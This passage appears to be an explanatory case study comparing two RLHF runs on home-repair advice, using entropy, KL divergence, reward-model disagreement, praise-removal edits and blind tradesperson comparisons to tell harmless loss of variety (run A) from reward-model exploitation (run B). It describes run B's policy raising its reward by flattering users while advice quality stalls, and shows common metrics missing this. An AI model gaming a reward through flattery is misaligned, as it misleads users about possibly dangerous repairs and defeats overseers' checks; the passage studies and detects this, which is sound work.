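| 6. Dominant kind's share under the reference policy | 5% | 30% |
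| 7. Rise in proxy reward that remains after edits to form | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 8. Win rate in 200 blind human comparisons | 62% | 39% |

Entropy shows that both policies now rely on one kind of answer, which is what the developers need to inspect. The KL divergence is more than three times as large in run A because its policy came to rely on a kind of answer that had been rare. Two policies matched on entropy may therefore differ in KL.

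The held-out judge's score rises in both runs, though less in run B. But the judge may, like the reward model, give higher scores to praise, in which case run B's true gain in quality is smaller than 0.6 and could even be negative. Before accepting run B, the developers should also look at the scores prompt by prompt, starting with the plans that contain the most dangerous mistakes.

Disagreement and likelihood both wrongly flag run A. Its answers were rare under the reference policy, so the reward models had been trained on few like them and give them conflicting scores. Run B's praise was common from the start, and all the reward models have learned to reward it. A developer who relied on KL divergence, disagreement and likelihood would stop run A and release run B.

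The edits reverse that judgement. When an editor removes the praise from run B's answers but keeps the advice, the rise in proxy reward shrinks from 1.5 to 0.3. Rewriting run A's answers in plainer prose, but keeping the correction, reduces run A's rise only to 1.3. Most of run B's rise therefore came from praise, although this does not yet prove that its answers are worse.

The developers ask experienced tradespeople to compare the dominant kind of answer in each run with the reference policy's answers to the same messages. The tradespeople have enough time to check each plan and are asked which answer would lead to the safer and more effective repair. If they had no preference, chance would produce a result as lopsided as either run's in fewer than 1 in 300 audits. Run A is therefore a case of harmless loss of variety, and run B of reward-model exploitation.

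Raters may prefer answers that are more convincing but no better, so the developers also have them judge answers known to be wrong. The raters accept wrong answers from run A about as often as those from the reference policy, so the verdict on run A does not change.

Run A may still have narrowed too far. To check, the developers sample repeated answers to messages whose plans contain no mistake, to see whether the policy now invents one. They do the same for plans that involve work only a professional should do, to see whether the policy has stopped recommending a professional.
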